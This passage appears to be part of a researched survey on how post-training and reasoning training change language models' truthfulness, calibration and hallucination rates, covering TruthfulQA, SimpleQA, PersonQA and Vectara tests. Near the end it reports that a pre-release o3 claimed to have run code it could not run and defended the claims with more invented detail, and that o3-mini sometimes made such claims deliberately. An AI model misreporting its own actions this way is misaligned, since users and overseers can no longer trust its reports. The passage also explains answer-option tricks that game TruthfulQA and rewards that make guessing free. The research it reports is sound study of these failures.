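Post-training had a small effect at first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports small but significant gains over GPT-3 of the same size, except in the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which did slightly worse. The gains also appeared on questions that Lin and colleagues had not filtered against GPT-3. OpenAI's graders judged around 29% of the best version's answers both truthful and informative. Other graders, using a random sample of answers, put the figure at 38%.

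Hedging may explain some of that disagreement. OpenAI told the people rating answers to reward humility, and suspects this made the model hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. The pumpkin would very likely explode, so graders have to decide whether such an answer is cautious or wrong.

Later chat models made larger gains. According to Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), post-training raised truthfulness by about 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on model size. The 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat gave truthful answers to 70% of questions, and 97% of its answers were informative, so it can't have reached that score by declining to answer.

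The individual answers are more mixed. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) lists questions that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 got wrong and its chat version got right. When asked what happens to coaches at midnight, the base model answered that they get fired, while the chat model answered that they don't transform into anything. On other questions the chat model passed by saying it was just an AI without personal opinions or friends, which is true but has little to do with identifying false popular beliefs.

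The content of the post-training data also matters. *How Far Can Camels Go?* compares versions of the same LLaMA model trained on different collections of examples. One collection, ShareGPT, consists of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and another is a mix of human-written datasets.

| What changed | Models compared | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | GPT-3, 350 million to 175 billion | 37% → 20% | 14% → 18% |
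| Size | LLaMA, 7 billion to 65 billion | 26% → 45% | 24% → 31% |
| Prompt | GPT-3 175 billion, default to helpful | 20% → 58% | 18% → 21% |
| Post-training | LLaMA 65 billion, base to ShareGPT | 45% → 77% | 31% → 64% |
| Post-training | LLaMA 65 billion, base to human-written mix | 45% → 42% | 31% → 40% |

Training on ShareGPT doubled the share of truthful and informative answers, a much larger gain than came from increasing model size from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. But training on the human-written mix slightly lowered truthfulness. Teaching a model to behave like an assistant therefore does not by itself make it avoid misconceptions. The ShareGPT version probably learned some of its habits from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already post-trained.

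OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows a similar pattern. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at picking out the true statement. The large improvement came after training on human preferences, which also made the model's confidence less well calibrated. The finished model correctly answered that you can teach an old dog new tricks, but when asked for the surname of a singer called Elvis whose father was an actor, it still chose Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins.

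*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), however, tested models before and after preference training by asking them to choose the correct answer from four or five options, and found that accuracy fell by 25% on average. Most of the loss came from the initial training on example answers. This drop is hard to reconcile with the gains for Llama 2-Chat and GPT-4, unless the outcome depends on the model and the training data, as the LLaMA comparison suggests.

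*Truth Forest* (2023) suggests that base models hold more true answers than they give. The researchers adjusted a model's internal signals while it wrote, without retraining it. The combined score for truth and informativeness rose from about 38% to 56% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 59% to 77% for its chat version. This adjustment can't add much knowledge, so the base model must have had some of the answers already. However, the researchers used TruthfulQA itself to develop the adjustment, so some of the gain could come from learning what the benchmark's correct answers look like.

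### Shortcuts in the multiple-choice version

By the time of GPT-4, many researchers were using TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions instead of free answers, because multiple choice is easy to grade. In January 2025, *Gaming TruthfulQA*, by Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout), showed that someone could pick most of the right options without seeing the questions.

One question is whether water can be turned into wine. The options are that it cannot, that miracles allow it, that Jesus did it, and that it can. If the second or third option were true, the fourth would be true as well. Only one option is supposed to be correct, so the second and third can be ruled out. Of the remaining two, the correct answer is "No", which stands out because the other three options are all versions of yes.

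Turner examined 256 questions and calculated that combining these two tricks would give 79.6% accuracy. Alex Cloud pointed out a logical flaw in how Turner had applied the first trick, so the figure may be slightly too high. Random guessing gives about 22%, and GPT-4 scored around 60% at its release. Turner also had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the tricks to the answer options with the question hidden, and it scored about 67%.

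This shows that a model could score well without knowing the facts, but not that models did so. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a binary version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer of similar length and form. They argue that if models had been exploiting the extra options, capable models should do better with more options than with two. Nearly all did better with two, but guessing between two options already gives 50%, which weakens this evidence. Models that did well on the old version also did well on the new one. This is more reassuring, but it would also happen if the same models were good at both facts and test-taking.

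The original scoring method is less exposed to this problem because Lin and colleagues computed the probability of each answer separately, so the model never saw the options side by side. The shortcuts became available when others started to show all the options at once. The shortcuts also do not affect the free-answer results for LLaMA, InstructGPT or Llama 2-Chat, which include a substantial part of the reversal.

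The web page *Judging by the cover* reports that even in the binary version, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and that true answers tend to be longer and more hedged. Post-training that makes a chat model quick to deny and qualify things could therefore raise its score without teaching it any new facts.

### Contamination and present use

The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so later training text may include them. Developers could also deliberately train on them or on close copies. The GPT-4 report states in a footnote that OpenAI did not check its post-training data for TruthfulQA questions, and GPT-4's score improved most during post-training. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from having seen the test.

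Models probably score much higher when they have seen examples from the test. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.5% on the multiple-choice version with 256 TruthfulQA examples in its prompt. Lin and colleagues had warned against including such examples because they suspected the results would overstate how truthful a model is in practice.

Even without contamination, developers can target the kind of error that TruthfulQA measures. Evans and colleagues describe this as a legitimate use of the test during post-training. They report that recent base models improve with scale but still score well below chat models of similar general ability, and they take this as a sign that post-training makes models more likely to tell the truth. Their explanation fits the LLaMA and GPT-4 results. Those results also fit a narrower change, in which models learn to debunk superstitions about cracked mirrors and black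 cats but could still invent a stranger's birthday.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model that Evans and colleagues tested, was probably close to human performance on the binary version of TruthfulQA, which leaves little room to tell newer models apart. Scores also correlate closely with general ability. Meta and OpenAI included TruthfulQA in the papers that introduced LLaMA, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in 2023, but OpenAI used SimpleQA when it compared the hallucinations of two newer models in 2025. Academic researchers kept using TruthfulQA for longer. *TruthFlow* (2025), which proposes a way of correcting a model's internal signals, used it as the main test of six open models from Meta, Mistral and Google. It is unclear how many laboratories still report it for the models they released in 2026.

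## What post-training does to a base model's errors

Post-training raised TruthfulQA scores for several models, but TruthfulQA mostly covers popular misconceptions. To see how post-training affects ordinary factual errors, researchers compare a base model with the chatbot its developer built from it. These comparisons suggest that the chatbot keeps most of the base model's knowledge. Post-training changes how often the model answers, how confident it is, and how well it recalls facts it has already learned, and these changes can add errors as well as remove them.

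### Making a fair comparison

The base model and the chatbot should get the same questions, but they need different prompts. Researchers usually begin a base model's prompt with a few questions and their answers (a "few-shot" prompt), which makes a short answer the most likely continuation. A chatbot needs a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's messages from its own.

The chat template alone can change whether a model guesses or abstains. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku receives the fragment "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continues with "Pickleball", which is a guess. When a user asks the same thing in a chat, it replies that it can't find a record of a sports figure with that name. The model has the same information about Batkin in both cases, but a grader would count the first output as an error and the second as an abstention. Base models rarely abstain unless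 the prompt shows them how, so a lower error rate after post-training may come from abstention alone. Evaluations therefore need to score accuracy, abstention and calibration separately.

*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) points out that models that abstain more answer fewer and easier questions, so it compares error rates at matched coverage, meaning that both models answer about the same share of questions. Suppose a chatbot answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 18 of them wrong, while its base model answers all 100 and gets 50 wrong. The fair comparison is with the base model's 60 most confident answers. If 18 of those are also wrong, the chatbot answers less often but is no better than its base model at identifying which questions it can answer correctly.

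Chatbots also tend to write longer answers, which contain more claims that can be wrong and are harder to grade automatically. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that an answer that doesn't exactly match the reference list may be a valid one the list omits, not a hallucination.

### Early results from OpenAI and Anthropic

In the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI measured how often GPT-3 and InstructGPT made up information in tasks such as summarizing, where the output should contain only what the prompt supplies. Graders found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. These rates measure faithfulness to the prompt, so they don't show that InstructGPT made fewer errors when answering from memory.

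The GPT-4 report found that the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions was worse after post-training. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Outsiders can't repeat this comparison because OpenAI has not published the GPT-4 base model.

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether language models can estimate their own accuracy. In one method, they showed a model a proposed answer and measured the probability it assigned to the answer being true. In another, they trained a model to predict what share of its sampled answers to a question would be correct. Researchers still use versions of both methods.

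### Higher accuracy and worse calibration

More recent studies use open models whose developers publish both the base and post-trained versions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six such pairs on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested each base model with a plain prompt, and each post-trained model with both the same prompt and its chat template. This separates the effect of the training from that of the chat format.

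The researchers treated the probability a model gave each of the four options as its confidence in that option. They sorted these probabilities into ten bands and measured how far each band's average probability was from the share of its options that were correct. The calibration gap in the table below is the weighted average of these distances.

| Model and parameters | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with template | Gap, base | Gap, post-trained with plain prompt | Gap, post-trained with template |
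|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 63% | 69% | 7 points | 12 points | 17 points |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74% | 79% | 6 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 68% | 73% | 4 points | 24 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81% | 83% | 4 points | 11 points | 14 points |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49% | 58% | 6 points | 38 points | 42 points |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73% | 74% | 10 points | 22 points | 25 points |

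Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. The calibration gap widened by about 16 points on average, 13 from the training itself and the rest from the chat template. The models had to choose an option, so higher accuracy meant fewer errors. But their probabilities became a worse guide to which answers were wrong, and so to when a model should abstain.

The base models' good calibration depends partly on how one measures it. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model to state its confidence as a percentage, its gap was 52 points, compared with 10 in the table. The post-trained version's gap was 68 points. When they used the chat template, all six post-trained models had larger gaps than their base models with each of the three ways of asking for confidence.

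The chat format also makes post-trained models more confident in answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer, once as its own reply and once as a suggestion from the user, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure of what it just wrote is therefore a poor check. Presenting the answer as the user's reduces the overconfidence without retraining.

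Multiple-choice questions don't show what happens when a model has to write its own answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with trivia questions, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems. The researchers gave base and post-trained models the same kind of prompt, with five worked examples, and sampled 50 answers to each question. A second model grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The researchers used the share of samples in the largest group as the tested model's confidence.

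Across more than 650 tests, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. The small base models had far less knowledge, but their answers varied more when they were likely to be wrong.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal that it is guessing. A well-calibrated base model asked for a stranger's birthday gives a different date each time, and almost all of the dates are wrong. An overconfident model may instead repeat one wrong date. Post-training doesn't always remove the variation, since DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

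### Why preference training causes overconfidence

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of training rewards. Pretraining penalizes overconfidence, such as when a base model is 70% confident in a group of answers but only 60% are right. Training on people's preferences has no such penalty, so it raises the probability of answers people prefer even if the model becomes more confident than its accuracy justifies.

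They checked this on three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained on example dialogues, and a version further trained by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only the third was badly calibrated. This result fits their explanation, because training on example dialogues is still text prediction, but it comes from a single family of models.

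Training on people's preferences can make the problem worse. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two studies of the effects. Leng and others found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. Xiao and others attribute poor calibration to models concentrating on one preferred answer at the expense of alternatives that might be right. If people also prefer longer answers, the response-level error rate can rise.

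Post-trained models may also be more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing questions accounted for more of the variation in Llama 2-Chat's answers than in Llama 2's. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the decline in calibration occurs because developers train models to score well on what they measure, and they generally don't measure calibration.

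According to Kalai and colleagues' theory, a model that makes no errors must be miscalibrated, but miscalibration does not always reduce errors. A model that always declines to give a stranger's birthday and one that always answers 3 July are both poorly calibrated as predictors of text, but only the first avoids giving a wrong date.

### What happens to the base model's knowledge

Post-training seems not to change where a model stores facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They replaced the models' internal signals, one position at a time, with those produced by "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded which replacements pushed the model towards judging the statement true. The results for the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B were almost identical, with correlations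 of at least 0.98 on seven sets of statements. Signals from the base model also worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed.

The test used simple statements about topics like cities, numbers and translations, and located where a model retrieves facts. It can't show that post-training preserved every fact. Some training examples make a model worse at recalling facts it had already learned, especially examples that contain facts new to it.

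Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, isolated this effect in PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They used questions about people, places and organizations, such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" To test what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt and collected both its most likely answers and random samples. They classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the correct answer, which was the case for about 36% of the facts.

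They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions. The model learned the known facts quickly and the unknown ones slowly. When training stopped early, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did little harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all and answered the test questions less accurately. A straight-line formula described the results fairly well:

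accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned during fine-tuning, and *u* is the same share for unknown facts. Learning to answer unknown questions lowers accuracy slightly more than learning to answer the same number of known ones raises it.

The effect is clearest when all the training examples are of one kind:

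| How often the base model had answered the training questions correctly | Test accuracy, early stop | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts, early stop | Accuracy on well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

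After long training on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the "well-known facts" in the test set wrong. These are facts for which the base model's most likely answer had always been correct.

The best training examples were facts that the base model got right only some of the time. Training on them gave 70% accuracy on similar test questions, compared with 60% for training on facts the model always got right. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce errors without adding knowledge, by helping a model recall facts it partly knows more reliably.

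There are two plausible explanations for the harm. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that each unknown example trains the model to give an answer it has no basis for, and that the model then does the same elsewhere. They support this with the finding that the harm spread to kinds of questions absent from the training data. For example, learning where obscure places are located made the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

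The other explanation is that new facts interfere with old ones. In an experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on known facts that were not in the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left out the new facts. They describe the loss as forgetting. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged what a model had learned about others in pretraining, and that mixing old facts back into the training data only partly prevented this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts, which also suggests interference.

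Both mechanisms may operate at once, and it is unclear how much either contributes to the errors of commercial chatbots. Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short questions, and the large losses in accuracy appeared only after many passes through the data. They used accuracy as a proxy for hallucination, which is reasonable because the model always gave an answer. Developers have still taken the risk seriously. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the post-training examples for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining.

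### Training a model to make fewer errors

Developers can keep training questions about facts the model doesn't know and change the answers to "I don't know", instead of removing those facts from the data. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model. This table converts the accuracy they reported among attempted answers into shares of all questions.

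| | Trained to answer, early stop | Trained to abstain on unknown facts, early stop | Trained to answer, 50 passes | Trained to abstain on unknown facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43% | 36% | 39% | 34% |
| Wrong | 57% | 22% | 61% | 21% |
| Abstained | 0% | 41% | 0% | 44% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 100% | 35% | 100% | 32% |

At the early stop, the error rate fell by 35 points and accuracy by 7. If the model had withheld the same number of answers at random, accuracy would have fallen by 18 points, so the model had learned to recognize many of the questions it would get wrong. Long training also did much less damage. These results don't settle which explanation is right, because the new answers taught the model neither to guess nor to memorize unfamiliar facts.

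Kang and others, also in 2024, helped explain why these examples are effective. They found that when a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, its response resembles the responses to unfamiliar questions in its training data. It guesses confidently if those were confident answers and abstains if they were admissions of ignorance.

*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) reports a weaker result from training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to abstain. Only 57% of the model's abstentions were appropriate, and it abstained on 64% of the questions where it should have. This shows that a model can learn to say "I don't know" without learning when to say it, but it is weak evidence about the method in general because it comes from one small model that had already been through post-training.

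Longer answers need a different approach because a single biography can mix facts that are new to the model with facts that aren't. In a 2024 experiment from the FLAME project, a model trained on biographies written with the help of retrieved documents was less factual than the same model trained on biographies written without them, probably because the retrieved text contained facts that were new to the model.

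Developers can also train a model on answers ranked by accuracy instead of by people's preferences. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues sampled several answers from Llama 2, estimated how many of the claims in each were true, and trained the model to favor the more accurate answers. The trained 7-billion-parameter model had a factual error rate 58% lower than Llama 2-Chat's in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions. They used direct preference optimization, the same algorithm that had made Mistral overconfident, so the result depends on how the answers are ranked as well as on the algorithm. Developers can go further and explicitly reward a model for abstaining.

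### How models recognize what they know

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a sign in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal signals into separate components, or "features". They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

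Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a "known" feature, while the misspelled "Michael Joordan" activated an "unknown" one. The same features distinguished known from unknown names across all four kinds of names. The "unknown" features were also more active on the titles of songs released after the models' training.

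Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, then tested whether they affected the chat model's answers. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the same signal made it decline far less often. The unaltered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer once they strengthened a "known" feature.

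This suggests that the base model already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that post-training teaches the chatbot to use the distinction. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1. The "unknown" features also reduce the model's attention to the name in the components that retrieve facts about it, so they affect what the model recalls as well as whether it abstains.

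Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to use a similar mechanism in which declining is the default. A group of "can't answer" features activates in any chat, whatever the question. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names suppress this group and the model answers basketball. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the familiar-name features, so the model declines. Artificially strengthening those features makes the model name a sport for Batkin, sometimes chess.

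The mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but hasn't learned the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku names "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. His name weakly activates the familiar-name features, which seems enough to suppress the default refusal. The model then picks a plausible paper from his field. Weakening those features makes it decline. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declines without any intervention.

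Recognizing a name is therefore only a rough substitute for knowing the answer, and questions about people who are well known for one thing may be a common source of confident errors. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that might help identify such errors. Among questions the model answered, the feature was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones. In a random pair of one wrong and one correct answer, it is more active for the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

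The account is incomplete. Changing Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers often requires much stronger signals than the model normally produces, and strengthening its "unknown name" features is not enough to make it decline the question about Michael Jordan.

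## Why some reasoning models hallucinated more

The reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model mostly rewards it for solving problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and programming problems. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model, o3, gave about twice as many false answers to questions about people as the older o1. Since o1 also reasons before it answers, reasoning alone can't explain the difference.

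### o1, o3 and o4-mini

The figures come from the o3 and o4-mini system card, a document about safety tests that OpenAI (2025) published with the models. They cover two tests, SimpleQA and PersonQA, the second of which is a set of questions about people that draws on publicly available facts. OpenAI reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate" for each test, and the last two columns below are calculated from those two measures.

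| Test | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (OpenAI) | Neither right nor wrong | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 16/53 = 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 33/41 = 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 48/64 = 75% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 44/53 = 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51/51 = 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 79/80 = 99% |

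The calculated columns assume that OpenAI divided both of its rates by all questions. This is unclear because OpenAI describes the tests as measuring accuracy on "attempted answers". But the right and wrong shares of attempted answers should add up to 100%, and o1's PersonQA figures add up to only 63%. The o4-mini figures for SimpleQA are also close to those OpenAI later published in a table that lists abstentions separately. The "neither" column probably consists mostly of abstentions, but could include some partial answers.

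If the assumption is right, o3 attempted many questions that o1 would have declined. Per hundred PersonQA questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. Only about 41% of these additional answers were correct, compared with 75% of the answers o1 gave, so o1 had mostly been declining questions it was likely to get wrong. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives a score of 31 for o1 and 26 for o3.

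OpenAI's explanation is that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", so it makes more correct claims and more false ones. On short questions, this mostly means answering more of them, which fits the table. But this doesn't explain why o3 abstained so rarely, and OpenAI said that finding the cause would take more research.

PersonQA got most of the attention at the time. Five days after the release, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a passage from OpenAI on his blog that named only that test (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's current version of the passage also covers SimpleQA, where the hallucination rate rose only 7 percentage points from o1 to o3, partly because o1, like o3, rarely abstained on that test.

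OpenAI attributes o4-mini's poor results to its size, since smaller models store less knowledge. That explains the low accuracy, but a model with less knowledge can also decline to answer more often instead of answering wrongly. Small reasoning models don't have to give many wrong answers. According to TechSpot, o3-mini, an earlier small reasoning model, had a PersonQA hallucination rate of 14.8%, slightly lower than o1's.

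### DeepSeek-R1 and harmless additions

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 and its chat model V3 from the same base model. The company Vectara had the two models summarize short articles, then used a classifier called HHEM to check the summaries against the articles. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reports a hallucination rate of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3. Vectara then repeated the check with pairs of language models as judges, and did the same for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and non-reasoning model GPT-4o.

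| Judge | V3 | R1 (reasoning) | GPT-4o | o1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's classifier | 3.9% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.7% | 3.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

R1 hallucinated more than V3 under every judge, but its rate was 3.7 times V3's under Vectara's classifier and only about 1.5 times under the others. For OpenAI's models, whether the reasoning models hallucinated more at all depends on the judge.

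Vectara's follow-up post, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, helps explain the discrepancy. One article said that the show *Weekly Idol* had two hosts, and R1's summary called it a South Korean show. Another reported that police had found plants in an "elaborate grow house", and R1 wrote that the plants were cannabis. Both details are correct, but neither is in the article R1 was summarizing. Vectara calls such additions "benign" hallucinations.

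Vectara took 50 articles for which the classifier had flagged one model's summary but not the other's, and asked five people to review the summaries. The reviewers found unsupported statements in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. Of these, 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's were benign, leaving 13 more serious cases for R1 and 12 for V3. Because Vectara picked cases where the models differed, these counts don't show how often either model hallucinates in general. They do suggest that much of the gap comes from true details that R1 added from memory. Adding such details is still risky, because some of the information a model has memorized is false.

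The judges' disagreement may come from the same additions. Vectara had a language model judge R1's 50 summaries using a prompt from Google's FACTS test. The model agreed with the human reviewers on only 17% of them, while the classifier agreed on 88%. This comparison probably overstates the classifier's advantage, because Vectara developed the classifier and had also used it to choose the sample.

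Vectara also tested whether R1's reasoning was responsible for its hallucinations. It gave V3 the chain of thought that R1 had written for each article and told V3 to use it for the summary. V3's hallucination rate was 3.3%, slightly lower than before. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered the rate to 1.5%. So the hallucinations don't seem to come from the reasoning text, or at least V3 didn't copy them into its summaries. Vectara suspects that the way DeepSeek trained R1 caused them, but has no direct evidence.

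Other pairs on Vectara's leaderboard also suggest that differences in training matter. The hallucination rate rose from 1.3% to 1.8% between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its reasoning version, and from 3.0% to 16.1% between Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and its reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. If reasoning itself caused the additions, the increases would probably be more similar.

### Rewards that make guessing free

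The main change in o3 was that it abstained less often, and the rewards used in reasoning training are a plausible cause. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favors guessing even when the guess is probably wrong.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained each of four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the problems before this training and 8% after it. Refusal rates also fell in the other models, most of them to near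 zero.

In one problem, for example, someone writes consecutive whole numbers beginning with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. Song and colleagues removed "beginning with 1", so the erased number can no longer be determined. The model assumed there were 18 numbers, which the problem doesn't state, and answered 37.

In a second version of the training, the researchers replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and gave the point for "I don't know". The table shows how the results changed.

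| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Correct on MATH-500 (answerable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

This is fairly strong evidence because the training method stayed the same and only the problems and the matching reward changed. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems before it learned to decline. Accuracy on other mathematics tests mostly fell by less than 5 points, though it fell by 10 points on one test with only 40 questions.

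The improvement on factual questions is harder to interpret. The test consists of questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, and Song and colleagues did not include a matching set of answerable factual questions. A model that refuses 99% of unanswerable questions may also refuse many that it could have answered correctly. Two of the researchers also reviewed a sample of the rewritten problems used for training and judged about 13% unsuitable, some because they could still be solved.

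OpenAI has not published the rewards it used for o3, so outsiders can't check whether the same thing happened with that model. OpenAI also trained o1 by reinforcement learning, yet o1 declined or otherwise avoided more than a third of the PersonQA questions. If rewards caused the difference, OpenAI must have changed them, used more of this training, or done less to counteract its effects.

### Invented accounts of the model's own actions

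Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 and found that it often claimed to have taken actions it couldn't take, a kind of false statement that PersonQA doesn't cover. In one conversation, it wrote that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. When users questioned such claims, the model often defended them with more invented details.

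Rewards for final answers could also encourage this, because a program that checks only the answer doesn't penalize a false account of how the model reached it. Neil Chowdhury of Transluce suggested that the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's reasoning models may amplify problems that ordinary post-training reduces but doesn't remove. Transluce proposed the loss of earlier reasoning as a second cause. OpenAI's models lose their chain of thought between turns of a conversation, so when a user asks how the model reached an earlier answer, it has no record to consult and may make up an explanation.

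Based on similar behavior in o3-mini, Halstead and Westover suspect a different cause, deliberative alignment, which is OpenAI's method of training a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. When they asked o3-mini to do things it couldn't do, it sometimes claimed to have done them, and its chain of thought often showed that the claim was deliberate. That would make the false claims a failure of honesty rather than a gap in knowledge. They present their explanation as a hypothesis and propose experiments to distinguish it from others. The hypothesis would not account for the PersonQA results, since a question about a person doesn't require the model to report its own actions.

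### Different routes to a reasoning model

Some developers train reasoning models by first fine-tuning them on worked examples with long chains of thought and then using reinforcement learning. Others use only one of these methods. Fine-tuning on examples written by a stronger model is a form of distillation and a cheap way to make a small reasoning model.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared models from all three routes with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a set of easier trivia questions. The table lists six of their twelve comparisons.

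| Training for reasoning | Models compared | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
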